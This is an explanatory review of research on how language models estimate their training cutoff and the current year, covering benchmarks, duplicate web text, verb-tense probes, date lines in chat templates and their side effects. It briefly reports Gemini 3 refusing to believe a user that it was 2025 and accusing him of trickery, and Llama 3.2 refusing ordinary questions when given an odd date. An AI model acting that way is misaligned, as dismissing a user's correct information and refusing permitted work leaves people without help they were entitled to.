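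These rates also cover questions about invented things and obscure facts, though models that did well on post-cutoff events tended to do well on those too. The program that classified the answers exaggerated the differences between models compared with human coders. Newer models are not necessarily more cautious, since Claude 3 Haiku, from 2024, gave an unqualified false answer only 11% of the time. On the post-cutoff questions, the 14 models together gave an unqualified correct answer 4.8% of the time, so they had little knowledge that a refusal could hide.

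The newest models are harder to test. Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff for Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The questions on the *LLMLagBench* leaderboard stop in 2025, so a model whose knowledge of the news extends through June 2026 should show no final drop. The months in Jia's test end in June 2026, so none fall after the reported cutoff. FinDendro's facts run until September 2026, but only about 50 of them, before the controls for guessing, cover the three months after the cutoff. Researchers will need new questions about the second half of 2026 to find out where these models' knowledge ends.

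## Evidence from the training data

Testing a model with questions can show that its knowledge thins out before its reported cutoff, but not why. A few developers have published their training text, so researchers can count how often each version of a page, or each year, appears in it.

### Monthly versions of Wikipedia

Cheng and colleagues introduced the effective cutoff, the date of the version of a document that a model predicts best. To measure it, they took the 5,000 most edited Wikipedia pages and collected a version of each for every month from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version. For each month, they dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the perplexity values and averaged the rest.

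To check the result, the researchers searched public training sets containing nearly four trillion tokens and retrieved the ten documents most similar to each Wikipedia page. They counted a document as a copy if changing less than 20% of its characters would turn it into one of the page's monthly versions, and assigned it to the month with the closest version. If perplexity reflects the training text, it should be lowest for the months with the most copies.

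Models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources, had their lowest perplexity for March 2020, and the Pile includes three copies of Wikipedia from that month. RedPajama, a public imitation of the training data for Meta's LLaMA, includes Wikipedia from March 2023, but a model trained on it had its lowest perplexity for mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama were versions from before 2023, concentrated around mid-2019.

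Perplexity sometimes gives an accurate cutoff date. Cheng and colleagues also tested several models on *New York Times* articles grouped by month of publication. Perplexity started to rise in early 2020, when the models' web data ended. The error in the early estimates therefore seems to come from pages that exist in many versions.

Newer models have a similar gap. Van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia test on five models with a December 2023 cutoff and got dates 37 to 63 months too early. The method is imprecise, since it gave dates 18 months apart for two sizes of Llama 3.2 with the same reported cutoff. Cheng and colleagues also warn that the lowest point is not always sharp.

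A model with an effective cutoff of 2019 may still have learned about later events. Most of the wording on a page has nothing to do with recent events, so a model can assign the highest probability to the 2019 version of a football club's page and still correctly name who managed the club in 2022.

### Old text in new web crawls

Much of the training text comes from Common Crawl, an organization that regularly downloads a large part of the web and publishes the result. A crawl from 2023 includes older text that was still online that year, such as copies of Wikipedia articles that websites made in 2016 and never updated.

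Two studies roughly estimate how much of a crawl is new. According to *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026), only 30–40% of the web addresses in crawls from March 2024 to mid-2025 had never appeared in an earlier crawl. New addresses are an imperfect measure of new text, because they can hold old text and the text at known addresses can change. *RefinedGAW* (2026) compares the text itself across repeated crawls of German academic websites. Text that no earlier crawl had collected made up 92.4% of the web-page text in February 2013 and 40.5% in June 2025. For PDFs, the share fell from 49.4% to 8.3%. Some of this decline was inevitable, because each new crawl is compared with more earlier crawls. Some of the text counted as new may also have been written long before a crawl first collected it.

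Developers sometimes keep repeated copies on purpose. FineWeb, a large public collection built from Common Crawl, removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls, because its developers found that removing them everywhere made models worse. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) extracted state-media articles from such data. Keeping one copy per web address reduced the English articles from 79 million to 21 million, so each had appeared almost four times on average. Repeated crawling probably gives older articles more weight, because an article from 2015 can appear in dozens of crawls, while one published just before the last crawl can appear only once. However, the study did not count copies by age.

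### Near-copies that survive duplicate removal

Other developers try to remove all duplicates, but edited versions of a page often survive. In RefinedWeb, the web dataset used to train the Falcon models, Cheng and colleagues found two versions of the Wikipedia article on the Qing dynasty with long passages that differed only in their footnote numbers. RefinedWeb's developers had excluded Wikipedia's website, but copies on other sites remained. RedPajama contained one version of the article on Adam Sandler ten times.

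The usual method for finding near-copies, MinHash, splits each page into short overlapping sequences of words. The similarity of two pages, *s*, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of different sequences in both pages together. RefinedWeb's program computes 450 groups of 20 values for each page, and each value has a probability *s* of matching the other page's. It treats the pages as duplicates if all 20 values match in at least one group, which happens with probability

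1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports that its MinHash deduplication catches 99.4% of document pairs with a similarity of 0.8 and 76% of those at 0.75. The rate falls quickly at lower similarities.

An edit that a human reader would hardly notice can take a pair below that level. Suppose the sequences are five words long and a page has a footnote number every 25 words. If an editor adds one reference at the top, every later number goes up by one. Each changed number alters the five sequences that contain it, so out of every 25 sequences, the two versions share 20 and each has five of its own. Their similarity is 20/30, or 0.67, and the formula gives only a 13% chance of catching the pair.

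The Pythia models provide the best evidence that duplicate text affects the effective cutoff, because their developers trained one set on the Pile and another on the Pile without duplicates. Removing duplicates deleted the extra copies of the March 2020 Wikipedia but left older versions from the web, and the models' effective cutoff for Wikipedia moved earlier.

The choice of which copy to keep also matters. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) kept the most recently crawled copy, and fewer than 20% of the pages collected around 2020 survived. This favors recent crawls, though a recently crawled page can still contain old text. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) keeps one copy but lets developers give pages with many copies more weight in training, up to a limit. That probably favors older pages, which have had more time to be copied, but it also favors any news story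 that many sites reprint on the same day.

### Thin coverage of the last months

Even a training set without duplicates would probably contain less text about its last few months, because people go on writing about events for years. A plane crash leads to news reports within hours, an official investigation a year later, and perhaps a book after that. The table shows how this could mislead a model whose training data end in December 2025. It assumes that people eventually write 100 pages about each month: 20 by the end of the month itself, 40 after half a year, 60 after one year, 80 after two years and 100 after four.

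| Month of the events | Time until the data end | Pages in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | 4 years | 100 |
| December 2023 | 2 years | 80 |
| December 2024 | 1 year | 60 |
| March 2025 | 9 months | 50 |
| June 2025 | 6 months | 40 |
| December 2025 | None | 20 |

If the model places its cutoff at the last month with at least half the usual amount of text, it will answer March 2025, nine months too early. A model trained a year later would have about 75 pages on March 2025, but it would place its own cutoff in March 2026, again nine months too early.

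This explanation is an inference. Nobody appears to have measured how the amount of text about a given month grows over the following years, or shown that models use it to judge their cutoffs. The nearest measurements show that new text is often about old events. In the archive of disaster reports that *From UNDRR Reports to Event Records* (2026) analyzed, 73.1% of the documents with a known publication year came out between 2010 and 2021, but only 44.8% of the dated event records were about those years. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, GPT-4o labeled about 98% of a sample of newly published Wikipedia text as historical, compared with 8% of a sample of newly published BBC text. *Approaches for Enriching and Improving Textual Knowledge Bases* (2018) studied the delay between the first news report of an event and its Wikipedia page, which shows when Wikipedia coverage begins but not how it grows.

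van Adrichem and colleagues come closest to counting text by year. They looked for the word "In" followed by a year in the training data of OLMo 2, which run to December 2023. The most frequent year was 2008 in the first stage of pretraining and 2010 in the second. A model that simply named the year with the most text would therefore be more than a decade out. When they asked the pretrained models for the current year, the average answers ranged from 2011 to 2016, so the volume of text may pull the answer back but doesn't determine it alone.

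Models also do worse on questions about recent years. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (2024) tested models on questions generated from daily news and found that every model's accuracy declined faster after about September 2021. The researchers suggest that this is because earlier periods are overrepresented in training data and because many websites began to block crawlers after ChatGPT became popular. Blocked crawlers or shared sources of text fit this shared date, and the February 2023 drop that 13 models share in *LLMLagBench*, better than slow accumulation of text does. If slow accumulation were the cause, the thinly covered months should move with each model's cutoff.

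### Cutoff statements copied from other models

Thin coverage is also a poor explanation for GPT-OSS-120B's self-reported cutoff of September 2021. That date is almost three years before the model's reported cutoff and is the same as GPT-3.5's. Web pages that quote a chatbot's answer about its cutoff can end up in the pretraining data of later models, which may then repeat the date.

Post-training can mislead a model about its cutoff more directly, because developers often train new models on answers written by existing ones. Nathan Lambert of Ai2 writes in Interconnects' *Olmo 3* that the first two post-training recipes for Olmo 3 use the output of leading open and closed models. If some of those answers mention a cutoff, the new model may learn to give another model's date as its own.

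Statements about a date cutoff do get into training data. *OLMo 2 32B* (2025) reports that Ai2 removed post-training examples mentioning a date cutoff that came from synthetic data generation. Ai2 also removed such examples from the preferred answers in the data that teaches the model which of two answers is better. The paper does not give the number of examples or report whether earlier models had repeated those dates, so it shows that the statements were present but not what effect they had.

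Van Adrichem and colleagues post-trained OLMo 2 1B on eight versions of its data, shifting every year in each version by a fixed amount, from 35 years back to 200 years forward. The year the model gave as the current one shifted by the same amount, to within a year. When they removed every example containing a number of 1000 or more, the model answered 2021 instead of 2023. Post-training data can therefore determine which year a model gives as the present, and may influence its stated cutoff in the same way. To test this, researchers could train one model on the data from before Ai2's removal and another on the data from after it, then ask both for their cutoffs.

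*LLMLagBench* explains GPT-OSS-120B's answer differently, suggesting that the model's developers may have trained it to be very cautious about what it knows, or that it may be bad at assessing its own knowledge. September 2021 is also when accuracy began to fall faster in *Are LLMs Prescient?*, so a model that judged its cutoff by how much it knew might arrive at the same date without copying it.

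Comparing models with different cutoffs is one way to separate these explanations. If copying is the cause, many models should give the same old date, whereas thin coverage should produce dates that move with the cutoff. Gemini 2.0 Flash also gave September 2021 in one answer, although its scores on the news questions did not drop until June 2024, nine months after those of GPT-OSS-120B. This favors copying, but two models are too few to settle it.

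### What open data can prove

When a model's training data is open, researchers can count the copies of each version of a page. To show that those copies caused an error, they also need to train a model on altered data, as in the Pythia comparison and the experiment with shifted years. Training is expensive, so these experiments mostly use small models, and larger models could behave differently.

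Cheng and colleagues also ran the Wikipedia test on Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, whose parameters are public but whose training data are not. The effective cutoffs of Llama 2 and Mistral were much earlier than the reported ones, while Gemma's was around 2021. Gemma's developers may have added extra copies of a recent Wikipedia or been better at removing old ones, but outsiders cannot tell which. Marc Marone, one of the researchers, told Ai2 that the team "can't verify our findings like we could for Olmo". The test cannot be run on models available only through an interface that hides the probabilities of the input text.

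Closed models may have the same problems. *LSHBloom* (2024) lists GPT-3, Gopher and Llama 3 among the models whose developers used MinHash, so their training data probably also contained edited versions of the same pages. Developers can compensate by adding copies of the newest version, as the Pile's developers did, but readers can't tell from a reported cutoff whether they have. For example, Anthropic's help page gives January 2026 as the end of Claude Opus 4.7's training data, which could be correct whether 1% or 20% of the text was about 2025.

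## Evidence from inside the model

With access to a model's parameters, researchers can read the probability it assigns to every possible next word, and can alter its computation partway through to see whether the answer changes. Van Adrichem and colleagues used both methods to study which year language models treat as the present. They found two different notions of the current year in the same model, and changing one usually left the other nearly unchanged.

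### Two measures of the current year

The first measure uses verb tense. After "In 1960 there", a likely next word is "was", while after "In 2090 there" it is "will". The *associative current year* is the first year at which the past tense becomes less probable than the present or future tense:

associative current year = the smallest *y* for which P(was or were) < P(is, are or will) after "In *y* there"

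Suppose a model gives the past tense a probability of 70% for 2021, 51% for 2022 and 38% for 2023, and gives the present and future tenses a combined 22%, 41% and 54% for the same years. Its associative current year is 2023, the first of the three in which the present and future together are more likely than the past. They count together because English uses present forms for both, as in "In 2027 there is an eclipse".

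The *declarative current year* is the year a model gives when asked what year it is. The study used ten prompts, such as "As of today, what is the year?", and rounded the average answer to a whole year. Base models, which have only been through pretraining, got unfinished sentences to complete instead, such as "Today, the year is".

Six other openings gave a similar switch in tense, so the result does not depend on one phrase. The researchers also tried 12 sentences with the verb before the year, such as "The economy was strong in 2019". In these, both tenses became more probable as the year approached the cutoff and much less probable after it. This pattern also marks the cutoff, but in a different way from a switch between tenses.

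The models' factual answers were a much poorer guide to the current year. The researchers asked OLMo 2 models about 18 titles and events that change over time, such as the host of the most recent Winter Olympics. An answer of "PyeongChang" implies a year between 2018 and 2021. The two base models' training data end in 2023, but they gave the answer that was correct that year for only 4% of prompts, and an answer that had been correct earlier for 81%. After the first step of post-training, the models declined to answer 54% of the questions and gave the up-to-date answer to 25%. A model can therefore switch tense at the right year and still name an old Olympic host as the latest.

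### Verb tense compared with perplexity

The table compares the associative year with the date from the Wikipedia perplexity test in *Dated Data*, for 13 base models.

| Model | End of training data | Associative year | Perplexity date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, Pythia 1.4B, GPT-NeoX 20B | September 2020 | 2020 | March 2020 |
| Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J 6B | September 2020 | 2019 | March 2020 |
| OLMo 7B | Early 2023 | 2022 | Early 2020 |
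| Falcon-RW 7B | Early 2023 | 2021 | January 2020 |
| RedPajama 7B | June 2023 | 2021 | June 2019 |
| OLMo 2 1B | December 2023 | 2023 | October 2018 |
| OLMo 2 7B | December 2023 | 2024 | September 2018 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | December 2023 | 2022 | November 2020 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 2022 | May 2019 |

The associative year differs from the cutoff by an average of 0.85 years, and the perplexity date by 2.71 years. The two methods are about equally accurate for the five models with a 2020 cutoff. Nearly all of the difference in average error comes from the eight newer models, for which the perplexity date is about four years too early and the associative year is off by about one year.

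The test is limited because the thirteen models have cutoffs in only two years. Guessing 2022 for every model would be off by 1.4 years on average, a smaller error than perplexity gives. But the associative year does separate the two groups. It is 2019 or 2020 for every model with the earlier cutoff and between 2021 and 2024 for every model with the later one. It is too early for eight models, correct for four and too late for one.

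Adding a month to the prompt reduced the average error to 0.75 years. OLMo 2 7B's date was January 2029, five years too late, while the other 12 models were off by less than five months on average.

The two methods can give different dates even when both work, because they measure different things. Many old copies of a page move the perplexity date back, but they should have little effect on the verb after "In 2021 there", because a page from 2019 rarely mentions 2021. Most sentences about 2021 come from that year or later, and the later ones use the past tense. The associative year can therefore be close to the end of the training data even when most of the text is much older. Perplexity on a tax code is the better test of which version of it a model has learned, while verb tense is better for estimating when the training data as a whole end.

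### When OLMo 2 learns each year

OLMo 2's developers published its training data and intermediate versions of the model, so van Adrichem and colleagues could follow both years through training. The first stage of pretraining used a large collection of web text, and the second used a smaller, higher-quality selection. Instruction training, the first step of post-training, used example requests with good answers.

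| Measure | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | After instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Associative year, 1B model | 2021 | 2023 | Little change |
| Associative year, 7B model | 2022 | 2024 | Little change |
| Declarative year, 1B model | 2015 ± 2.3 | 2011 ± 15.0 | 2023 ± 0 |
| Declarative year, 7B model | 2016 ± 3.7 | 2016 ± 3.8 | 2023 ± 0 |

The figures after "±" are standard deviations across the ten prompts.

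The associative year follows the pretraining text. The researchers counted which verbs came after the exact phrase "In [year] there" in samples of the data, then applied the same definition to the counts. This gave 2020 for the first stage and 2024 for the second. A looser count, of any sentence containing both "in [year]" and one of the verbs, gave 2017 and 2023. Between the two stages, the associative year moved later in both counts and in all the models.

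The declarative year varies widely before instruction training. Base models gave their preferred year a probability of about 5% on average, compared with more than 50% after instruction training. The training could have this effect by teaching the model to answer such questions consistently, or through the years that appear in the training examples.

The experiments with altered training data separate these effects. One removed the examples that contained years, about a quarter of the data. The 1B model's answers still agreed with each other after this training, but the year they agreed on was 2021, with an average probability of 19%. A control model trained on the full data gave 2023 a probability of 47.5%. The 2021 answer may come from other clues to the date in the remaining examples, or from pretraining.

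When the researchers instead shifted the years in the examples, the year the model stated moved with them. Learning to follow instructions therefore seems to make the model's answers consistent, while the years in the examples largely determine which year it gives.

### Swapping and disabling parts of the computation

A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes several thousand numbers, called activations, for every token. To find where OLMo 2 7B determines the tense, van Adrichem and colleagues ran it on pairs of prompts such as "In 1960, there" and "In 2090, there". They copied a single weighted sum of the activations at one token from one run into the other and checked whether the model's prediction changed from "was" to "will". A change would show that the weighted sum carries information that controls the tense.

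The swap worked at the last token of the year, in layers 4 to 22 of the model's 32. Swapping a random weighted sum gave the expected tense only 14% of the time, the same as the share of pairs where the tense should not have changed. The method also found nothing in a model with random parameters.

Replacing a year with a number from an arithmetic problem, such as the 1741 in "4 - 3 + 1741 is", worked in the early layers but mostly failed in the late ones. The early layers may therefore represent all four-digit numbers in much the same way, and the later layers may distinguish dates from other numbers.

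In a second kind of test, the researchers disabled a component by setting its output to zero in five neighboring layers. The tense changed most when they did this in early layers at the year, or in late layers at the last word of the prompt. This resembles how models recall facts. Earlier research suggests that a model completing "The capital of France is" first gathers information about France at the word "France", then picks out the capital at the end of the prompt. Here the year corresponds to France and the tense to the capital. If the comparison holds, the model may have learned a tense for each year separately, rather than storing one current year and comparing other years with it. The "current year" would then be only the point where the tenses change.

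The researchers found no consistent location for the declarative year. They disabled components while the model processed four kinds of prompt, which asked for today's date or the current year, either as a question or as a line to complete. The tokens and layers that mattered varied with the wording. The first token often mattered most, even when it had nothing to do with time, probably because models attend heavily to the first token of any text.

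This evidence is weaker than the result for the associative year, because the researchers did not try swaps on the declarative year and disabling components could miss a mechanism that the wordings share.

### Other traces of time in models

Models represent the order of years. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the activations for the years of the twentieth century form a curve like a timeline. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace such curves to how often words appear together. How often a text mentions two years together depends mainly on how far apart the years are, and Karkada and colleagues prove that a simple model trained on such counts will place the years along a curve.

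They also tested months, which form a circle. The circle remained when they removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year. Van Adrichem and colleagues see this as consistent with the associative year's resistance to prompts. The link is loose, since the experiment was about how months are arranged, not which year is current.

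Date reasoning tends to be better when a model's activations represent years in a more orderly way, at least in some languages. Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 15,000 questions in five languages in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In languages with plenty of training text, the best predictor of accuracy was how well a linear formula could recover the year from the activations. In languages with little training text, such as Hausa, accuracy depended more on how the model splits dates into tokens. Gemma 3, for example, splits "Oktoba", the Hausa word for October, into three tokens.

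The year a model treats as the present is harder to find on this timeline. Li and colleagues estimated a reference year from models' ratings of how similar two years are. The estimates were 2010 for Llama 3.1 70B, 2011 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2020 for Qwen2.5 72B and 2024 for GPT-4o. Between 0.67% and 1.71% of the units they examined responded more strongly to "Year: 1874" than to "Number: 1874", and in the larger models these units were least active near the reference year. However, the ratings may not measure what a model treats as the present at all, because Llama's estimate is 13 years before its cutoff and Li and colleagues warn that other properties of the numbers affect the estimates.

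Researchers can trace how a year in a question affects a model's answer. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Does Time Have Its Place?*, studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another. Disabling one or two of them in Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, cut the average probability of the right answer for a given year from 35.4% to 26.0%. In Llama 2 7B, that probability fell from 29.7% to 25.6%. Recall of facts that do not change over time was almost unaffected. With the heads disabled, Llama 2 often assigned a higher probability to an answer from another year, such as an earlier or later president, than to the right one.

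*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (Niwa, Kaneko and Inui, 2026) reports that the year in a prompt affects the model's answer by two routes. Its prompts included "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for", where changing the year to 2020 changes the answer from Real Madrid to Juventus. In one route, the year alters the activations at Ronaldo's name so that they favor the club of that year. In the other, information about the year passes directly to the end of the prompt, and upper layers use it to favor one club. The two effects are roughly additive, and in 73–82% of the cases where at least one route helped, both did. This could explain why disabling a few heads only partly reduced accuracy in the earlier study.

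Niwa and colleagues studied four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and always put the year at the start of the sentence. A question about "the most recent" event contains no year for either route to use, so the model has to get one from somewhere else.

Models may also keep some record of when in training they learned a fact, which could in principle help them report their own cutoffs. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained Llama 3.2 1B on six sets of facts in turn, with people's names replaced by invented ones. A simple classifier could use the model's activations to tell with over 90% accuracy whether a name came from the first or the last set, even for names the classifier had not seen. After 30 further rounds of training on all six sets mixed together, the classifier was still right about 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

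In a version of the experiment with two sets of names, the model itself could report with 80% accuracy which set a name came from, but only after extra training on that question. A model could have information about its own learning that it does not normally use in its answers. This information would not directly reveal its cutoff, because models do not learn about events in the order they happened.

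### Attempts to change both years

Van Adrichem and colleagues tried to move both current years in OLMo 2 1B to new target years. They tested system prompts with all 351 years from 1900 to 2250, and the other methods with eight years between 1988 and 2223.

| Method | Declarative year | Associative year |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt giving the year, after ordinary instruction training | Correct for 50.7% of targets | Correct for 1.4% |
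| The same, after instruction training that included such a prompt | Correct for 94.6% | Correct for 1.7% |
| Instruction training on shifted years | Within one year of all eight targets | Correct for one of eight |
| Editing the parameters to change the declarative year | Correct for all eight | Stayed between 2020 and 2023 |
| Editing the parameters to change the associative year | Stayed at 2022 or 2023 | Within six years of all eight |

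The edits fit the idea that the model learns which tense goes with each year. The researchers changed the declarative year by editing a single statement, "The current year is", but to change the associative year they had to edit the link between year and tense for many years at once.

Training on shifted years moved the associative year forwards more easily than backwards. With targets of 1988, 2005, 2008 and 2017, it ended at 2020 every time. With targets of 2029, 2041 and 2058, it reached 2029, 2040 and 2050, but with a target of 2223 it ended at 2022. Pretraining data contain many past-tense sentences about 1995 and few sentences of any kind about 2045, so there may have been less to overwrite for future years. But with targets of 2041 and 2058, the model's tenses fitted the target year worse than they would have if past and future tense had been equally likely for every year.

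System prompts set the associative year to exactly the target in six of 351 cases (1.7%), but that figure understates what a prompt can do near the cutoff. The associative year always stayed between 2019 and 2030, so all six successes must be among the 12 targets in that range, a success rate of about half. One of them is 2029, six years after the cutoff. Most users need a model to work with a date a year or two after its training ended, and few need it to act as if the year were 1900 or 2250.

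The researchers repeated the prompt test on nine models from Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.5 families, again with 351 targets. The table shows how often each year matched the target exactly.

| Model | Declarative year correct | Associative year correct |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 28.8% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 23.1% | 39.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 98.6% | 31.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.6% | 25.6% |
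| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 57.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 34.5% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 100% | 53.3% |

A prompt can move the associative year in some models, since Qwen3.5 27B matched more than half the targets. Larger models did not consistently do better, and success on the associative measure did not predict success on the declarative one. Gemma 3 4B matched the target more often with its verb tense than with its stated year. Some of the low declarative scores may reflect strict scoring, because one answer ten years off moves the average of ten answers by a year, which counts as a failure.

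Other methods may shift more of a model's behavior at once. In *Time Travel Engine*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) added a fixed pattern to a model's activations as it wrote. This made its English more like Shakespeare's, with words such as "thou" and "hath", and changed the ideas in the text as well as the style. The periods they used span centuries, so the method is far too coarse to move a model from 2023 to 2026.

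A correct answer to "What year is it?" is therefore poor evidence that a model will treat that year as the present in everything it writes. Qwen3.5 9B repeated the year from its system prompt for all 351 targets, but its verb tenses matched only about four of them. Such a model could be told that the year is 2035, answer "2035", and still write about 2030 as the future.

It is unknown how far this applies to the leading models of 2026. The largest model tested has 27 billion parameters, the search for internal mechanisms covered only OLMo 2 7B, and most of the evidence for the associative year comes from variations on one short phrase. Verb tense is also only one of the things that should change with the date, and a model that uses the wrong tense might still calculate someone's age correctly from the year in its prompt.

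## What changes when a model is told the date

Public opinion can test which year a model treats as the present more broadly than verb tense can, because surveys record how attitudes change over the decades.

### Models that get no date

*ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) asked six models to predict how people in 72 countries had answered surveys from 1985 to 2022 on subjects such as trust, religion and gender roles. For each question, the models predicted the percentage of people who would choose each answer, first with no year in the prompt and then for particular years.

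The researchers compared two sets of answers using a distance that takes the order of the options into account. One question asked people in Bangladesh whether army rule is very good, fairly good, fairly bad or very bad. The running totals over the first three options were 1.0%, 6.8% and 29.9% in 1996, and 13.1%, 39.0% and 61.2% in 2018. The differences of 12.1, 32.2 and 31.3 percentage points average 25.2 points, so the distance is 0.25. Saha and colleagues call a distance of 0.20 or more a very strong shift.

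When the prompt gave no year, the predictions were closest to the newest survey in 46–48% of cases. This is weak evidence of a pull towards the past, since random picks would match the newest survey 50% of the time if there were two surveys, and less often if there were more. But it does show that the models do not reliably describe the present by default.

Naming a year hardly helped. It improved 20–44% of the predictions, depending on the model, and worsened a similar share. The main exception was very strong shifts in opinion, where naming the older year improved the predictions of all six models on average. In 80–87% of the survey pairs between which opinion had changed at least moderately, a model's predictions for both years were closer to the same survey. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, gave similar predictions for Canadian attitudes to abortion in 1999 and 2022, although those attitudes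 had changed markedly.

The researchers kept only the 75% of questions on which each model's undated prediction came closest to some survey, so complete ignorance of a country cannot explain these results. The models may have learned roughly what Canadians think about abortion without learning how their views changed. If so, adding a date to the prompt would have little effect.

### Gemini 3 and the year 2025

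A model that isn't told the date may also present its training cutoff as today's date, as in the forum complaint about GPT-4o. In a better-known case, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release on 18 November 2025 and wrote on X, "The model refused to believe me that it is 2025" (quoted in The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*).

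According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, Gemini 3's pretraining data ended in 2024 and it had no internet access at first. Its replies accused Karpathy of trickery. Once it could search the web, it accepted that the year was 2025 and apologized. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes its reply that it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock".

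This conversation shows that a model can reject a correct date, but a single conversation cannot show how often this happens. It also took place under early access, when the setup may have differed from the public product. Users sometimes state false things to test a model, so post-training may teach models to rely on search results more than on a user's message. To check this, researchers could give the same date in the system prompt, in the user's message or in a search result, and count how often the model uses it in each case.

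### How developers supply dates and cutoffs

Many models get the date from a chat template, which is code that comes with a model and turns a conversation into the text the model reads. *The Date You Didn't Set* examined the templates of six open models. All six print a fixed knowledge cutoff immediately before the date.

| Model | Cutoff in the template | Source of the date |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | December 2023 | Computer's clock |
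| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | 26 July 2024, unless the operator supplies a date |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1 October 2023 | Computer's clock, but only in the default system prompt |
| Granite 3.3 8B (IBM) | April 2024 | Computer's clock, but only in the default system prompt |
| gpt-oss-20B (OpenAI) | June 2024 | Computer's clock |
| SmolLM3 3B (Hugging Face) | June 2025 | Computer's clock |

These details can easily leave a model with the wrong date or none. If an operator runs Llama 3.1 in December 2026 without setting a date, the prompt will contain a date more than two years old. A programmer who writes a new system prompt for Mistral Small or Granite removes the date line, perhaps without noticing.

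The company that runs a closed model can add the date to the prompt on its own servers. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows GPT-5.1 giving the correct date even though the user's part of the prompt didn't contain it. The same model may therefore receive the date in one place but not in another. Claude, for example, may receive it in Anthropic's apps but not through the API.

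Developers also differ in what they publish about cutoffs. Jia could measure where knowledge ends for 12 models, of which seven had an official cutoff and five, all Chinese, did not. Jia describes only Anthropic as giving separate dates for the end of the training data and the end of reliable knowledge.

That distinction would be useful for other models too. Google gives January 2025 as the cutoff for two Gemini 2.5 models, but Jia's test put the end of their knowledge seven and eight months earlier. With only one date, readers can't tell how much of that gap is due to thin coverage. A second date narrows the gap but does not always close it, as with Claude Haiku 4.5.

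A model told its cutoff in the prompt may still give a different one. In *LLMLagBench*, GPT-OSS-120B gave September 2021 as its cutoff, while the template for the smaller GPT-OSS model lists June 2024. If the larger model received the same line, its answer contradicted the prompt, but the benchmark's setup may have left the line out.

### The side effects of a date line

The date in a prompt should not affect a model's answer to an algebra question. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested whether it does affect accuracy on such questions, using nine models and six benchmarks whose answers do not depend on the date. They ran each benchmark with every date in 2024 and changed nothing else in the prompt. The table shows the difference in accuracy between each model's best and worst dates.

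| Task | Average of nine models | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions | 2.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Mathematical word problems | 7.8 points | 14.4 points |
| Programming | 4.8 points | 7.3 points |

The date affected all nine models, most of all OpenAI's two GPT-OSS models. GPT-5.1's accuracy on one benchmark varied by up to 4 points over a week in December 2025. The date probably caused this variation, because GPT-5.1's scores were identical when the researchers ran the tests twice on the same day.

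These figures compare the best day of a year with the worst, and two ordinary days usually differ less. *The Date You Didn't Set* compared pairs of randomly chosen dates from 2024 to 2026 across six models and four benchmarks. Accuracy typically differed by 2.3 percentage points, but 6.6% of the answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. On a 96-question test, about six answers would change. If four became wrong and two became right, the score would fall by only two questions.

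Moving the date by one day changed 4.3% of the answers, about as many as changing how many questions the computer processed at once (4.2%). The effect therefore seems to have little to do with time. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found no date that was better for models in general. On a given date, two models' scores were on the same side of their yearly averages 51% of the time, which is what chance would give. Rewording the system prompt changed Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy about as much as changing the date did.

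Neither study measured how much a date line helps with questions that depend on the date, so the results are no reason to leave it out of an assistant's prompt. The results matter more for comparing test scores. Both papers recommend keeping the date fixed during a test and reporting it, although *Dating the Model* says removing it is better where possible.

### Refusals in the Llama models

Implausible dates had a larger effect on two models. *The Date You Didn't Set* used a search program to find the dates, up to the year 9999, that most changed each model's output. Only the two Llama models lost a statistically significant amount of accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B's score on multiple-choice questions fell by 36.5 points with the date 17 January 3846, and Llama 3.2 3B's score on a test of following instructions fell by 20.8 points with 28 September 1963.

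Of 41 answers from Llama 3.2 3B that were right with an ordinary date but wrong with one from 1963, 61% were refusals. One refusal began from the premise that the model's "knowledge stopped in 1963". The template may have contributed, because it includes a cutoff of December 2023 directly above the date. A date in 1963 puts the present 60 years before that cutoff.

To test this, the researchers changed the stated cutoff to 1900, so that the odd dates came after it. The loss on multiple-choice questions disappeared, and the loss on following instructions fell from 20.8 to 5.2 points. But a cutoff of 3000, which is still later than the odd dates, also reduced the loss on following instructions, to 12.5 points. So the contradiction between the two lines is only part of the explanation.

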